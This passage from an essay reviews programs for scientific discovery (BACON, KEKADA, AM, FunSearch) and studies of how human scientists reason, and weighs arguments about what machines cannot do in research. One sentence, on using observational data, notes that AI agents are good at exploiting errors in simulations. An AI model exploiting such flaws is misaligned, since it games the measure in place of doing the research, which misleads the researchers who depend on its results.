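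BACON's ability to define new terms is more impressive. Suppose an experimenter joins two blocks with a spring, stretches it and lets go. For any pair, the ratio of the two accelerations is always the same. With block A as the first of the pair, the ratio is 1.2 for block B, 0.8 for C and 1.6 for D. BACON.4 stores these numbers as a property of each block. When it then pairs B with C, the ratio is 0.667, which is 0.8/1.2, and for B with D it is 1.33, or 1.6/1.2. One number for each block therefore predicts the result for every pair. Physicists call this number mass, and it was not among the variables the programmers had supplied. They had, however, chosen the experiment and specified that a block could take either place in a pair.

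*The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984) gives the team's most general defence, which is that it wanted methods sufficient for making such discoveries rather than an explanation of historical details. Using the wrong data matters less for this purpose, because a procedure that finds a law from certain inputs is sufficient given those inputs, whatever Kepler did. But in 1981 the team had set out to describe and explain discovery, and in a later book it hoped that the great discoverers would be pleased with its account of their work. Heeffer's objections are fair replies to those more ambitious claims.

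Some evidence suggests that people search as BACON does when given the same task. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990) reports an experiment in which 14 people looked for a law in Kepler's data without knowing what the numbers measured. Four found the third law and a fifth came close. The paper describes their rules of thumb as similar to BACON's, which supports BACON as a model of one step in discovery. But the experimenters had chosen the two columns for these people too, so the result doesn't show how Kepler came to compare distances with periods.

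Whether a program thinks like a human may not matter much to the prospects of machine discovery. Heeffer compares BACON to chess programs, which beat world champions without thinking like them. A discovery program could likewise be very useful without thinking like Kepler, but it would have to find something new, and Simon and colleagues acknowledged that theirs had not.

### KEKADA and surprising results

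BACON starts with finished data, but most scientists have to decide which experiment to do next. *Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (Kulkarni and Simon, 1990) describes KEKADA, a program that models this decision. Its main historical model was Hans Krebs, who in 1932 worked out with his assistant Kurt Henseleit how the liver makes urea. The evidence is unusually good because researchers at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science had both men's complete laboratory notebooks. Kulkarni and Simon relied on the historian Frederic Holmes's detailed study of the discovery.

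Before each experiment, KEKADA sets a range for the expected result, such as urea forming at a rate between 2 and 10 units. A result of 20 counts as a surprise, and the program sets aside its current task to investigate it. It can try to make the effect larger, test whether similar substances also produce it, remove ingredients one at a time to see which are necessary, or look for a connection with another unexplained result.

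One run follows Krebs's work on amino acids, the building blocks of proteins:

1. The program starts with a surprise that the user supplies. An amino acid called ornithine produces ammonia in slices of kidney.
2. It tries to enlarge the effect and fails. It then tests other amino acids and finds that they produce ammonia too, so it treats the effect as general.
3. It has three possible reactions to choose from, all supplied in advance. It tests the one that uses oxygen on alanine, a cheap and reactive amino acid, and the results fit.
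4. It works through more amino acids. Glutamic acid yields less of one product than expected, so the program turns to that.
5. It adds arsenite, which blocks some reactions, and expects no change in the ammonia. The ammonia increases, which is another surprise.
6. It considers whether something in the mixture had been using up ammonia. It combines glutamic acid with ammonia and gets glutamine, a substance that nobody had known to play a part in the body's chemistry.

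No single step seems mysterious, although a historian might easily have attributed the whole sequence to luck or intuition. The program could identify glutamine as worth investigating without having that information in advance, because it made predictions precise enough to be wrong and had a rule for what to do when they were.

KEKADA also rediscovered the urea cycle. Of its 43 rules, 28 apply to any field and 15 are specific to a field such as biochemistry, but none was written for a single problem. It did reasonably well on cases outside Krebs's work, including the structure of alcohol and the way a changing current in one coil produces a current in another. This makes it less likely that the rules only describe how Krebs discovered the cycle.

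KEKADA only proposed experiments, however, and the user typed in the results. A real biochemist also has to keep the tissue alive, measure small amounts of gas and decide whether an odd reading is a discovery or a mistake caused by something like a dirty flask. KEKADA's rule of dropping everything to pursue a surprise works well when the user takes the results from history, because every surprise is then real, but it could waste months in a laboratory where many odd readings are mistakes. Kulkarni and Simon concluded that KEKADA "would not be a good experimental scientist". They found that scientists use many more rules of thumb and can solve many more problems.

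Even a close match with the notebooks can't show that Krebs followed these rules. Holmes, Simon and Gerd Graßhoff each studied the discovery independently, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, and Graßhoff's group built its own simulation. If two different programs can reach the same result, we can't tell from the result which of them, if either, worked as Krebs did. The notebooks help because they record the order of the experiments, but they omit any ideas Krebs didn't write down.

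### Who chooses the inputs

A program called AM came closer to choosing its own questions. Douglas Lenat gave it about 115 basic concepts about sets, such as how to combine two of them, and hundreds of rules for finding new concepts and rating how interesting they were. Its only goal was to find interesting concepts, and it chose what to work on next by Lenat's standards of interest. Simon and colleagues report that after about an hour it had arrived at whole numbers, arithmetic and prime numbers. It also proposed that every even number is the sum of two primes, a famous unproved conjecture.

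Rating an idea is harder in science, where a formula can fit well and mean nothing. Heeffer cites the Titius–Bode law, an eighteenth-century formula that gives the distances of the planets as 0.4 + 0.3k, where k is 0 for Mercury and then 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It fits well as far as Uranus, if the dwarf planet Ceres is counted, but fails for Neptune. Kepler's third law also began as a pattern in numbers, but Newton later showed that it follows, very nearly, from gravity. A program given only the distances and periods can't identify which of the two patterns has a deeper explanation.

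Researchers still leave much of this to people. Langley (2024), in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery*, defines a discovery program's task as starting with data, background knowledge and a space of possible answers, and leaves out problem formulation. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, considers it an unresolved challenge for machines to invent concepts their designers did not specify. But machines have gone beyond rediscovery. King's team built Adam, a robot that chose and carried out experiments on yeast genes, and he calls it the first machine to make new scientific discoveries in this way.

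The BACON team guessed that scientists spend between 1% and 10% of their time finding laws in data, but said it had no measurements to support this. Heeffer, who quotes the estimate, thought even 1% was too high. By Amdahl's law, if the share were 10%, a program that did this work instantly would make a scientist at most 1.11 times as fast. Programs like KEKADA and Adam matter more for the speed of research because they also choose experiments, and Adam does the laboratory work as well.

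## Researchers observed while making discoveries

An observer has to be present to record the ideas that notebooks like Krebs's leave out. *How scientists think* describes a year that Dunbar, a psychologist, spent in four molecular biology laboratories at a major American university in the early 1990s. He asked other scientists (including a Nobel laureate) whom to study, approached six biologists with international reputations, and chose four.

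He followed 19 projects, choosing ones that had just started or were about to start, so he couldn't know which would succeed. In the largest laboratory, two of the four projects he followed led to discoveries that neither he nor the scientists had expected.

He spent the first four months getting to know the laboratories, and found that many new ideas came up at weekly meetings, where one member presents recent results and the others ask questions and suggest experiments. He therefore interviewed the presenter before each meeting, recorded it, and interviewed the presenter again afterwards to find out what had changed.

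Dunbar came to trust the recordings more than interviews, notebooks or papers, because the scientists often could not remember how an idea had developed. One postdoctoral researcher made a discovery at a meeting that Dunbar was taping. One week, one month, three months and nine months later, Dunbar asked him how it had happened. He never recalled the comparisons people had made at the meeting, or that his colleagues had done part of the reasoning.

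### A discovery on tape

The postdoc was studying an autoimmune disease, in which the body's defences attack its own tissue. (Dunbar changed the names of the diseases and some of the biology to keep the laboratory anonymous.) Biologists had long used a similar disease in rabbits as a model of the human one. The postdoc worked on a hamster version because his laboratory had unusually good facilities for it.

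His experiment involved two kinds of B-cell, a type of immune cell. One kind causes disease in the heart and the other causes disease in the joints. B-cells don't normally enter either place, and biologists had found only the first kind in the heart and only the second in the joints. He expected the same, but he found both kinds in both places.

The head of the laboratory asked how this had happened, and the postdoc didn't know. The head then asked more narrowly what the two kinds of cell had in common that could let them into the heart. The postdoc thought of a colleague's experiments and inferred that both kinds carried the same chemical modification. Several people used this idea to build an explanation, but it didn't account for some other findings, so they tried again.

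This time they dropped their shared assumption that a single mechanism both brought the cells into an organ and started the disease there. They proposed two separate mechanisms and worked out what each might be. Another postdoc compared this model with the human disease, and the group adjusted it to fit. By then the model had implications for whole classes of autoimmune disease, and everyone shouted in excitement. They then discussed further experiments, and one postdoc explained why a rival laboratory's methods had not led it to the same discovery.

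In Simon's terms the problem was ill-defined, because the group had to change the options while working on it, but no single step looks mysterious. Dunbar concludes that new concepts come from many small changes, made with the same kinds of reasoning that scientists use in routine work. This fits Simon's view that discovery needs no special theory. However, the excitement is not evidence that the model was right, and Dunbar's account ends with the meeting, before any later tests of the model.

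The reasoning took part of an afternoon, but the project had been going on for months, so doing the same reasoning in a minute would have saved very little time. A larger speedup would have to come from faster experiments, or from reasoning good enough to make some of them unnecessary.

### Analogies from nearby biology

Popular accounts of discovery often involve a comparison with something remote. Ernest Rutherford supposedly worked out the structure of the atom by thinking of the solar system, and August Kekulé supposedly found the ring structure of benzene by picturing a snake. Dunbar notes that some historians think neither comparison played any part.

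For his own count he used 16 meetings, four from each laboratory. Two coders independently marked every analogy, counting a comparison only if the speaker used it to explain or change an idea. They found 99:

| Purpose of the analogy | From the same organism | From another organism | From outside biology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explaining something | 23 | 20 | 2 |
| Forming a hypothesis | 3 | 20 | 0 |
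| Designing an experiment | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Fixing an experiment | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 57 | 2 |

In one of the two remote analogies, a scientist warned that a method for copying DNA will sometimes give the right result by luck, just as a monkey at a typewriter will eventually produce Shakespeare. This analogy illustrated the warning but suggested no new biology. Scientists drew their hypotheses mostly from comparisons with other organisms. For example, if a gene in the malaria parasite resembles a clam gene whose function biologists know, the malaria gene may have the same function.

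Computers were already finding many of these comparisons. In 31 of the 57 analogies to another organism, the scientist had entered a gene's sequence into a database and searched for similar genes. Of these 31 analogies, 17 suggested experimental methods and only 10 suggested a biological mechanism, whereas 16 of the 26 analogies that people found without a search were about mechanisms. The searches were possible because biologists store genes in a standard form, and Dunbar points out that other fields could search for analogies this way only if they recorded their knowledge in a similarly structured form.

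The counts don't show that making more analogies leads to more discoveries. One laboratory used 31 analogies in its four meetings, and all four of its projects led to major publications. But the laboratory with the weakest results used 30, and a successful HIV laboratory used only 13.

### Surprising results

Psychologists have often found that people neglect evidence against their own ideas. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed "even numbers going up by two", tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, and heard "yes" every time. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

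*How Scientists Reason* (Baker, 1994) describes a reply by Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha, who argued that testing cases that fit one's guess is often sensible, and misleads people here only because the true rule is broader than the guess. If the rule had been "even numbers going up by two and staying below 10", trying 8, 10, 12 would have shown at once that the guess was wrong.

Dunbar and his student Baker studied how scientists treated unexpected results at four meetings of the largest laboratory. Her thesis and his chapter apparently describe the same four meetings, so they count as one study. The meetings covered six experiments with 70 conditions. The results were as predicted in 22 conditions and unexpected in 18, and nobody had made a prediction for the other 30.

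Unexpected results were therefore 26% of the total, or 45% of those for which there was a prediction. Times Higher Education reported Dunbar as saying in a conference talk that more than half of the experiments in his recordings, by then from two universities, had produced unexpected results. The two figures may be compatible, since an experiment with several conditions can produce one unexpected result among many expected ones. Neither is a reliable rate for science in general, and Baker and Dunbar had picked this laboratory partly because it had many unexpected results to study.

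The scientists paid close attention to unexpected results. Presenters produced about ten passages of reasoning for each unexpected result and about two for each expected one. They tried to explain the result away in only 18 of the 179 passages about unexpected results. The rest of the group reacted similarly, with 176 exchanges about unexpected results and 23 about expected ones. Of the ten unexpected results that contradicted the scientist's hypothesis, eight led to a new hypothesis.

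But Dunbar found that the scientists ignored a surprise if it came early in a project and contradicted only a minor assumption, such as one made to get the experiment to work. They took it seriously if it contradicted a central assumption of the field or came late in the project. In the talk, he said that scientists first look for a fault in their methods and turn to theory only after a pattern of surprises. He said he had never seen anyone suddenly propose a theory because of one unexpected result. The meeting about autoimmune disease seems close to an exception, although that group had several findings to explain.

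This selectiveness is an advance on KEKADA, which interrupted its current work to pursue any surprising result, but it also has risks. Baker describes an experiment in which Michael Gorman told people that some of the feedback on their guesses might be wrong. All the feedback was correct, but they found the rule less often, partly because they dismissed contrary results as errors and partly because they spent time double-checking them.

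A meeting may also make scientists look more open to surprises than they are, because colleagues will ask about an odd result even if the presenter would rather ignore it. Trickett, Schunn and Trafton, in *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, therefore recorded scientists in their own offices. Two astronomers examined images of a ring-shaped galaxy for 53 minutes, and a physicist spent 15 minutes on a computer model of a laser hitting a pellet. The astronomers returned to each anomaly an average of 7.4 times before changing to a new image, compared with 1.7 times for each expected feature. The physicist's averages were 5.0 and 1.2.

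One anomaly was a large blob of hydrogen where no stars seemed to be forming. The astronomers tried three explanations and looked at several images, then agreed to "gloss over it". But they kept coming back to it for about 20 minutes, proposed four more explanations, and considered collecting more data. They didn't solve the puzzle in that session, so the recording is evidence of persistence rather than discovery. It does show that scientists may pursue a surprise without a large group pressing them to.

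### Reasoning shared across a group

Dunbar also examined a talk in the HIV laboratory, in which a postdoc drew 11 general conclusions from five sets of findings. His colleagues changed seven of them, narrowing three, broadening one, replacing two and discarding one. In that laboratory, 30% of the inferences combined premises from more than one person, and 12% involved more than two people.

Experiments on brainstorming had found that groups do no better than people working alone. Dunbar attributes this to the groups being strangers given an arbitrary task, while members of a laboratory share goals and background but each know slightly different things. This is plausible, but he couldn't test it because he didn't have the same scientists work on the same problem separately. If he is right, adding colleagues who all know the same things would help much less.

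### Searching for hypotheses and experiments

Controlled experiments make it easier to compare how different people approach the same problem. Klahr and Dunbar (1988), in *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning*, gave students a toy tank called BigTrak. The students learned to program it with instructions such as "forward 1" or "fire 1", then had to work out what the one remaining key, "repeat", did. The key takes a number, N, and makes the tank repeat the last N instructions once.

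Dunbar and Klahr (1988), in *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, report that 17 of the 20 students in the main study began by assuming that N was the number of repetitions, as it is for keys such as "fire". To discover their mistake, they had to choose a program that would reveal it:

| Hypothesis about "repeat N" | After "forward 1, repeat 1", the tank | After "forward 1, fire 1, turn right 15, repeat 2", the tank |
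| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats the whole program N times | goes forward again | does everything twice more |
| Repeats the last instruction N times | goes forward again | turns twice more |
| Repeats the last N instructions once (correct) | goes forward again | fires and turns once more |

The short program can't distinguish the three hypotheses, though it is a natural place to start. The students therefore had to search two spaces, possible hypotheses and possible experiments. A system like AlphaEvolve, by contrast, searches through programs using a test that people have already chosen.

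Nineteen of the 20 students found the rule, after an average of 20 minutes and 18 programs. Seven students, whom Dunbar and Klahr call Theorists, worked it out mainly by thinking. They noticed that the tank sometimes repeated one instruction and sometimes the whole program, and inferred that N might control how much the tank repeated. The other 13, the Experimenters, stopped stating hypotheses and varied their programs until one like the longer program in the table made the rule obvious. They needed more experiments than the Theorists.

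In a second study, ten other students had to list possible rules before they touched the key. Five listed the correct rule, and all ten then confirmed or found it after an average of only six minutes and fewer than six experiments. This suggests that thinking of alternatives first can greatly reduce the experimenting needed, though the groups were small and the six minutes don't include the time spent on the lists.

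Children aged about 8 to 11 did much worse, even though they had learned to use the toy equally well. Only two of 22 found the rule, but 14 were certain that they had. They kept assuming that N counted repetitions, and they didn't check new ideas against earlier results.

Dunbar made the task more like real science in *Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment* (1989). Participants used a simulated laboratory to discover how some genes control others, a problem based on François Jacob and Jacques Monod's Nobel Prize-winning work. They could remove genes, change the amount of nutrient and measure the enzymes produced. The correct answer was that some genes inhibit others, but the participants' training had introduced a different mechanism, so their first hypothesis was likely to fail. Dunbar writes that people in such experiments may ignore surprises and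 stick to their current goal until enough contrary evidence builds up. He suggests that working scientists do better because they have met many more surprises.

*Priming, analogy, and awareness in complex reasoning* (Schunn and Dunbar, 1996) used a similar task to test whether an idea can influence people without their noticing. Some participants solved a biochemistry problem involving inhibition the day before they tried the genetics problem. Dunbar cites this work as evidence that people are mostly unaware of the steps that lead them to a discovery, which is another reason to distrust scientists' recollections.

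Both the toy and the simulated laboratory leave out much of what scientists do. In *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery*, Schunn and Klahr (1995) add two searches, one for a way to represent the data and one for a general type of experiment. The students with the toy tank barely needed either, because they could see what the tank did and had only one kind of experiment to run.

### When scientists use imagination

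In *Everyday Scientific Imagination*, Stuart (2019) found that scientists in two systems biology laboratories tended to use imagination once a problem was specific, rather than at the start, when it was still vague. One laboratory built computer models and the other ran experiments. Stuart observed meetings and other gatherings for more than 20 hours and interviewed five people in depth.

When a problem was vague, such as how to improve a model of signals inside a cell, the scientists first asked practical questions like which models already existed, what data those models failed to explain, and who might know. They used imagination only after they had made the problem as specific as they could and other methods had failed. For example, when one student added a known feature to his model, the simulated molecules began to form endless chains. He imagined what might be interacting with what,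 and seriously considered only two solutions, an easy patch and a more realistic change that would take more computation.

If this is typical, much of the work on an ill-defined problem is making it nearly well-defined, and imagination helps with the rest. Stuart thinks this is usually sensible because people can't keep track of many possibilities at once. He allows for exceptions, such as the small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Physicists could not explain it by adjusting Newton's theory, but Einstein explained it by rethinking space, time and gravity.

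The heads of the two laboratories considered imagination important, while the most junior person interviewed distrusted it and preferred proof. This could just be a difference in personality, since there were only five people. Stuart also acknowledges that laboratory meetings are often about fixing specific faults, so he may have seen fewer people imagining solutions to broader problems.

### Abilities to compare with machines

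The observations come from a small number of people, mostly in biology, although Dunbar reports similar reasoning in biology laboratories at other universities and among doctors. He chose his four main laboratories for their success and had no ordinary ones to compare them with, so we can't tell which of their habits made them successful. Recordings also capture only what people say aloud. A scientist may have an idea alone and later present it as a finished hypothesis, so the recordings could exaggerate how much of the thinking happens in groups.

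Within those limits, the studies support a list of abilities that people use in research. They don't show whether machines lack these abilities, and the last column suggests what a fair test of that would need.

| Ability | Main evidence | What a fair test of a machine would include |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding which surprises to pursue | One immunology laboratory, two astronomers and a physicist | Real data containing some errors, with nothing to mark the surprises |
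| Finding a useful analogy | 16 meetings in four laboratories | No hint about where to look |
| Giving up a shared assumption | One recorded meeting and the toy tank | A problem that people usually describe wrongly |
| Choosing an experiment that separates hypotheses | 30 students with the toy tank | A free choice of experiments, each with a cost |
| Correcting a colleague's conclusions | One talk in the HIV laboratory | A mixture of sound and unsound conclusions |
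| Making a vague problem specific | Two systems biology laboratories | A vague goal instead of a prepared task |

Research taste is missing from the table because these studies hardly tested it. Dunbar believes the scientists he studied stood out mainly for choosing difficult, risky topics and for combining risky experiments with safer ones. But the laboratory heads had built their research programmes before he arrived, and he didn't follow scientists who took similar risks and failed.

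## Arguments about what human researchers can do and machines cannot

People who believe that machines cannot do what human researchers do have had to argue for it, because watching researchers work can't show what machines are unable to do. Their arguments, some much stronger than others, concern the abilities to form causal theories, know the limits of one's own competence, judge which experiments are worth running, handle equipment, and decide what matters.

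### Beliefs that run ahead of the data

Felin and Holweg, who study management, think new knowledge often starts with a belief that the evidence doesn't yet support. Someone holds it anyway, works out what would make it come true, and runs experiments that produce the missing evidence. They therefore object to the common view that rational people hold a belief only as firmly as the evidence supports it. They think a language model can't develop knowledge this way because it learns only which words tend to go together in text that people have already written.

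They imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything people had written by then. Far more of its training texts would have put the Earth at the centre of the universe than the Sun, so it would reject Galileo's view. It would be more likely to accept the astrology of Tycho Brahe, which had many educated followers.

But most scholars of 1633 would have given the same answers, so the model would only resemble an average scholar. Galileo also had a telescope, which he had used in 1610 to discover moons orbiting Jupiter, new evidence that not everything orbits the Earth. A fairer comparison would let the model choose where to point a telescope and learn from the observations.

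Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that people never would. Lord Kelvin said he had not "the slightest molecule of faith" in the idea. Otto Lilienthal died attempting to fly in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed in public nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. Wilbur Wright wrote that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".

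The Wrights divided flight into three problems: lift, propulsion and steering. To study lift, they built a wind tunnel, measured wings of many shapes at many angles, and found that Lilienthal's figures were too high. They also studied how birds position their wings in a turn, rather than how much birds weigh.

This example supports the value of a good theory better than the value of a bold belief. Lilienthal and Langley also believed in flight, but the Wrights differed in how they divided the problem and what they measured. Felin and Holweg report that the brothers grew more confident as they learned more about the mechanics, as anyone who followed the evidence would. LeConte mistakenly treated a limit on birds as a limit on engines. Felin and Holweg also concede that they chose the case with hindsight, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is deluded or merely early.

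People can also test an idea without believing it. Suppose a test of an unpopular idea costs $100 and would lead to an invention worth $1 million if the idea is right. The test is worth running even if that chance is only one in 1,000, because the average gain is $1,000. So a machine that matched its beliefs to the evidence could still have run the Wrights' experiments.

### Systems that run experiments

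A direct reply, *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (April 2024), argues that language models can hold contrarian views when asked. In its example, Claude 3 Sonnet said that an ordinary table is not conscious, but speculated that it might be when told to act as a creative scientist. This example doesn't support the argument much, because finding a contrarian idea worth testing is harder than saying something contrarian.

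The review's other, better argument is that an experiment is a sequence of actions, so a model that can learn to choose the next word might also learn to choose the next action. The review grants that a model unable to act on its surroundings can't create new knowledge about them. If that is right, whether a system can create such knowledge depends on whether it can run experiments, not on whether it learned by prediction.

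Some systems can already test new ideas. AlphaEvolve tests new programs and builds on the results. It found a record-breaking arrangement of spheres, which it can't have copied from its training data. King's robot Adam ran its own experiments on yeast. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a class of hybrid systems in which AI directs laboratory robots.

Later results also count against Felin and Holweg's claim that language models don't reason. They cited ARC, a set of puzzles that each follow an unfamiliar rule, as a challenge that would expose the models' reliance on memorized answers. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original version. Felin and Holweg did, however, limit their argument to past AI and the AI of the time in a footnote.

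The argument is partly right, because AI can't simply replace experiments with the large amounts of data that already exist. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. Hospital records might show that patients who took a certain drug recovered more often, but doctors may have given it mainly to healthier patients. To learn whether the drug caused the recovery, researchers normally have to decide at random who gets it. Without random assignment, they need strong assumptions about how doctors chose. Simulations can help, but most are crude approximations, and AI agents are good at exploiting the errors in them.

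This limit applies to people as much as to machines. People's advantage is that they already have hands, laboratories and permission to run trials.

People may also need less data than machines. Felin and Holweg estimate that a child hears about 36.5 million words in five years, while the large models of early 2024 trained on about 13 trillion, roughly 360,000 times as many. If models also needed that many times more experimental results, they would be useless in fields where each result takes months. But the ratio compares a model's training with a child learning a first language. A model is already trained when it starts a research project, and the ratio doesn't measure how many new results it would then need.

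### Competence, self-awareness and general knowledge

Some philosophers deny that AI can make discoveries at all, however useful its results. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, set out three principles behind this view. They take the first two from the philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini and base the third on work by several writers:

- **Competence:** a finding is a discovery only if it expresses the finder's competence in the field. The finder might have reached it by reasoning that specialists would recognize, or be able to explain why it matters.
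- **Reflection:** the finder must have some insight into that competence, including where it is weak.
- **General knowledge:** the finder must apply a broad understanding of the field. Marta Halina's example of a system that falls short is AlphaGo, which was brilliant at Go but could not play anything else.

These principles seem to explain why people judge two finds differently. In 2004 Neil Shubin, Edward Daeschler and Farish Jenkins found Tiktaalik, a fossil with features of both fish and four-legged animals, in the Canadian Arctic. They had worked out where such a fossil was likely to be and had searched for years. In 1974 farmers digging a well near Xi'an struck pieces of clay figures, which archaeologists recognized as part of an emperor's burial complex, the site of the Terracotta Army. Most people would say the palaeontologists made a scientific discovery and the farmers didn't.

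Duede and Friedman reply with a third case. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year PhD student, noticed what she called "scruff" on the charts from a new radio telescope. The signal came from a single patch of sky and repeated at regular intervals. She collected more data and told her supervisor, Antony Hewish. The source was the first known pulsar, a type of star that sends out regular pulses. Duede and Friedman argue that she plainly discovered it, although she lacked deep competence, did not know what to think of the signal, and was not applying a broad knowledge of astrophysics. If so, a machine that lacks these things could still make a discovery.

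Bell Burnell's case is less clear than Duede and Friedman suggest. She saw that the signal differed from everything else on the charts, which took a kind of competence, since most people would have missed it. Knowing that she didn't know what it meant is a kind of reflection. Duede and Friedman say that a suitably programmed machine could also go on collecting data when it was unsure. That seems right, but such a machine would have a modest ability to reflect, so it would not show that discovery is possible without reflection.

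How often work goes wrong without these abilities matters more for the speed of research than whether a discovery requires them. A system that can't tell when it is likely to be mistaken will waste laboratory time, even if it deserves full credit for its successes. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 25,000 runs of AI agents on scientific tasks. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26% of cases. People also ignore evidence, as Dunbar saw when biologists ignored surprises early in a project, but 68% seems high for anything that works unsupervised.

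### Revealing a gap and bridging one

Duede and Friedman define discovery by what it achieves rather than by the discoverer's abilities. In their view, a discoverer either reveals a gap in knowledge or bridges one. Bell Burnell revealed a gap, because existing astronomy could not explain her signal. The Tiktaalik team bridged a gap that biologists already knew about, between fish and the first land animals. The farmers did neither, since they dug up the figures by accident and archaeologists worked out what they meant.

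Their main AI example is a rule for packing bins, found by FunSearch (the predecessor of AlphaEvolve). Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the sizes of later items are known. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A standard rule, best-fit, puts each item into the bin that would have the least space left.

Suppose each bin holds 100 units, and an item of size 30 arrives when one bin has 38 units free and another has 70. Best-fit chooses the bin with 38 and leaves a gap of 8, which may never be filled. FunSearch's rule adjusts the score of the bin that best-fit would choose, partly by subtracting the fourth power of the gap, which is 4,096 for a gap of 8 but only 1 for a gap of 1. The rule therefore uses a bin that the item fits almost perfectly, but otherwise tends to choose one that will still have useful space left.

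This is a well-defined problem in Simon's sense. The researchers wrote a program that counted the bins and left one function blank for the language model to fill in. The other AI example, an imagined future version of AlphaFold that predicts the structure of an important protein, also starts from a question people have posed. Both cases bridge a gap, so they support the idea that machines can discover answers, but not that they can discover questions.

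Automated search suits a bridging problem best when a computer can test every attempt immediately, as with the bins. Some bridging problems are less well-defined. The Tiktaalik team knew roughly what they were looking for, but no program could score a site before they dug there, and they had to decide each year whether to go on.

Machines can also reveal gaps, at least in simple ways, as KEKADA did by flagging unexpected results. Krenn's computer-designed gravitational-wave detectors bridged one gap and revealed another, since nobody could explain why the designs worked.

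Duede and Friedman argue that a calculator isn't a discoverer because it only speeds up methods that people could already use in principle. This distinction is hard to maintain, because FunSearch found its packing rule by writing and testing about a million candidates, which people could in principle have done by hand. Duede and Friedman say that the researchers could not have found the rule without FunSearch, but they don't show how hard anyone had tried.

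### Research taste as a learned skill

Research taste can be explained as a learned sense of how informative an experiment will be, rather than as a rare gift. How much a laboratory learns depends on how many experiments it runs, how well it chooses them, and how much it learns from each. If it can run 100 experiments a year and one in ten is useful, choosing better, so that one in five is useful, would help as much as opening a second laboratory.

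Information theory gives a simple measure of how much an experiment teaches. If it has two possible results, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the information one can expect from it, in bits, is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An experiment with two equally likely outcomes gives 1 bit of information, while one whose result the researcher is already 95% sure of gives about 0.29 bits. The uncertain experiment is therefore the better choice unless it costs more than about 3.5 times as much.

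On this account, no amount of taste or intelligence lets a researcher skip experiments altogether. If nobody knows how a new material behaves under pressure, even a perfect reasoner has to test it. Better reasoning helps researchers choose more informative experiments, so they need fewer of them. A perfect simulation would be an exception, but building one would require already knowing the relevant laws.

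Taste also seems to be specific to a field. Experts who move to a new field usually have to spend time in it before they contribute much, which makes sense if taste comes from experience. Some habits, such as open-mindedness and careful planning, probably carry over. People also seem to differ in how quickly they learn, so some may have a gift for acquiring taste rather than innate taste.

If taste is learned, machines could learn it too, and copies of the same model could share the results of far more experiments than one person could run in a lifetime. But feedback would be hard to get, because it can take years to find out whether a line of research was a good choice, and scientists rarely publish the projects they decided against. Taste also goes out of date as a field moves on, so a machine would have to keep learning.

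Krenn and Champion describe attempts to build something like curiosity into software. Researchers rewarded game-playing agents for taking actions whose results they couldn't predict, and the agents learned to play many computer games without using the score. But random static is always unpredictable, so an agent could keep earning this reward by watching static forever. A measure called Bayesian surprise avoids this problem by counting only how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs, and static eventually stops changing them.

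These measures still don't identify which questions are worth answering. Counting the grains of sand on a beach, for example, would produce a great deal of information. Krenn's team had more than 100 research group leaders rate how interesting they found over 4,000 AI-generated ideas, but the team still can't explain what makes an idea interesting.

A machine may not need that explanation, because a program can learn to predict ratings without a definition of what they measure. In 2013 IBM's Chef Watson invented recipes by using data on what people liked to find combinations that were unusual but likely to taste pleasant, and chefs judged many of the results novel and good. But a chef can taste a dish the same day, while a scientist who finds an idea interesting may learn only years later that it leads nowhere.

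### Tacit knowledge and bodily skill

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He had earlier given the example of a cyclist, who avoids falling by steering into a curve. At half the speed, the same lean requires a curve four times as tight. Few cyclists know this rule, and telling it to a beginner doesn't help.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied physics laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone. They needed contact with people who had already built one.

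Bisht and colleagues apply this to AI that learns from scientific papers. They give the example of solid electrolytes, materials that could replace the liquid in batteries. Experienced researchers know which published recipes tend to produce unwanted by-products, which measurements depend on the shape of the sample, and which materials several groups have tried and quietly dropped. A model trained on every paper on the subject would still lack much of this knowledge.

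However, some of this knowledge is missing only because nobody published it. Bisht and colleagues themselves cite a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a program on failed experiments from unpublished records. The program was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new crystals. The study shows how much the literature leaves out, but also that a machine can learn the missing knowledge when someone supplies the records.

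Collins later distinguished this kind of unwritten knowledge from two others. Bodily knowledge, such as balance, is hard to put into words because of how our bodies and brains work. Collective knowledge comes from living in a society, such as knowing what drivers will tolerate from a cyclist in traffic. He thought machines could in principle have bodily skills, but that nobody knew how to give them collective knowledge. Language models have learned many social conventions from text, which weakens this last claim somewhat.

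Polanyi's argument applies only to what a machine can learn from words, and machines can also learn from practice. A Go program plays well even though people can't extract the rules for a good move from it. Similarly, a robot that ran thousands of syntheses could learn which recipes fail without anyone explaining why.

Teaching machines bodily skill is therefore more a question of cost and time than of principle. Bisht and colleagues suggest recording laboratory work on video and having experienced researchers annotate it, but they note that this would be expensive and hard to standardize. Until machines learn these skills, better software won't do much to speed up a laboratory that relies on a technician's hands.

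### Choosing what matters

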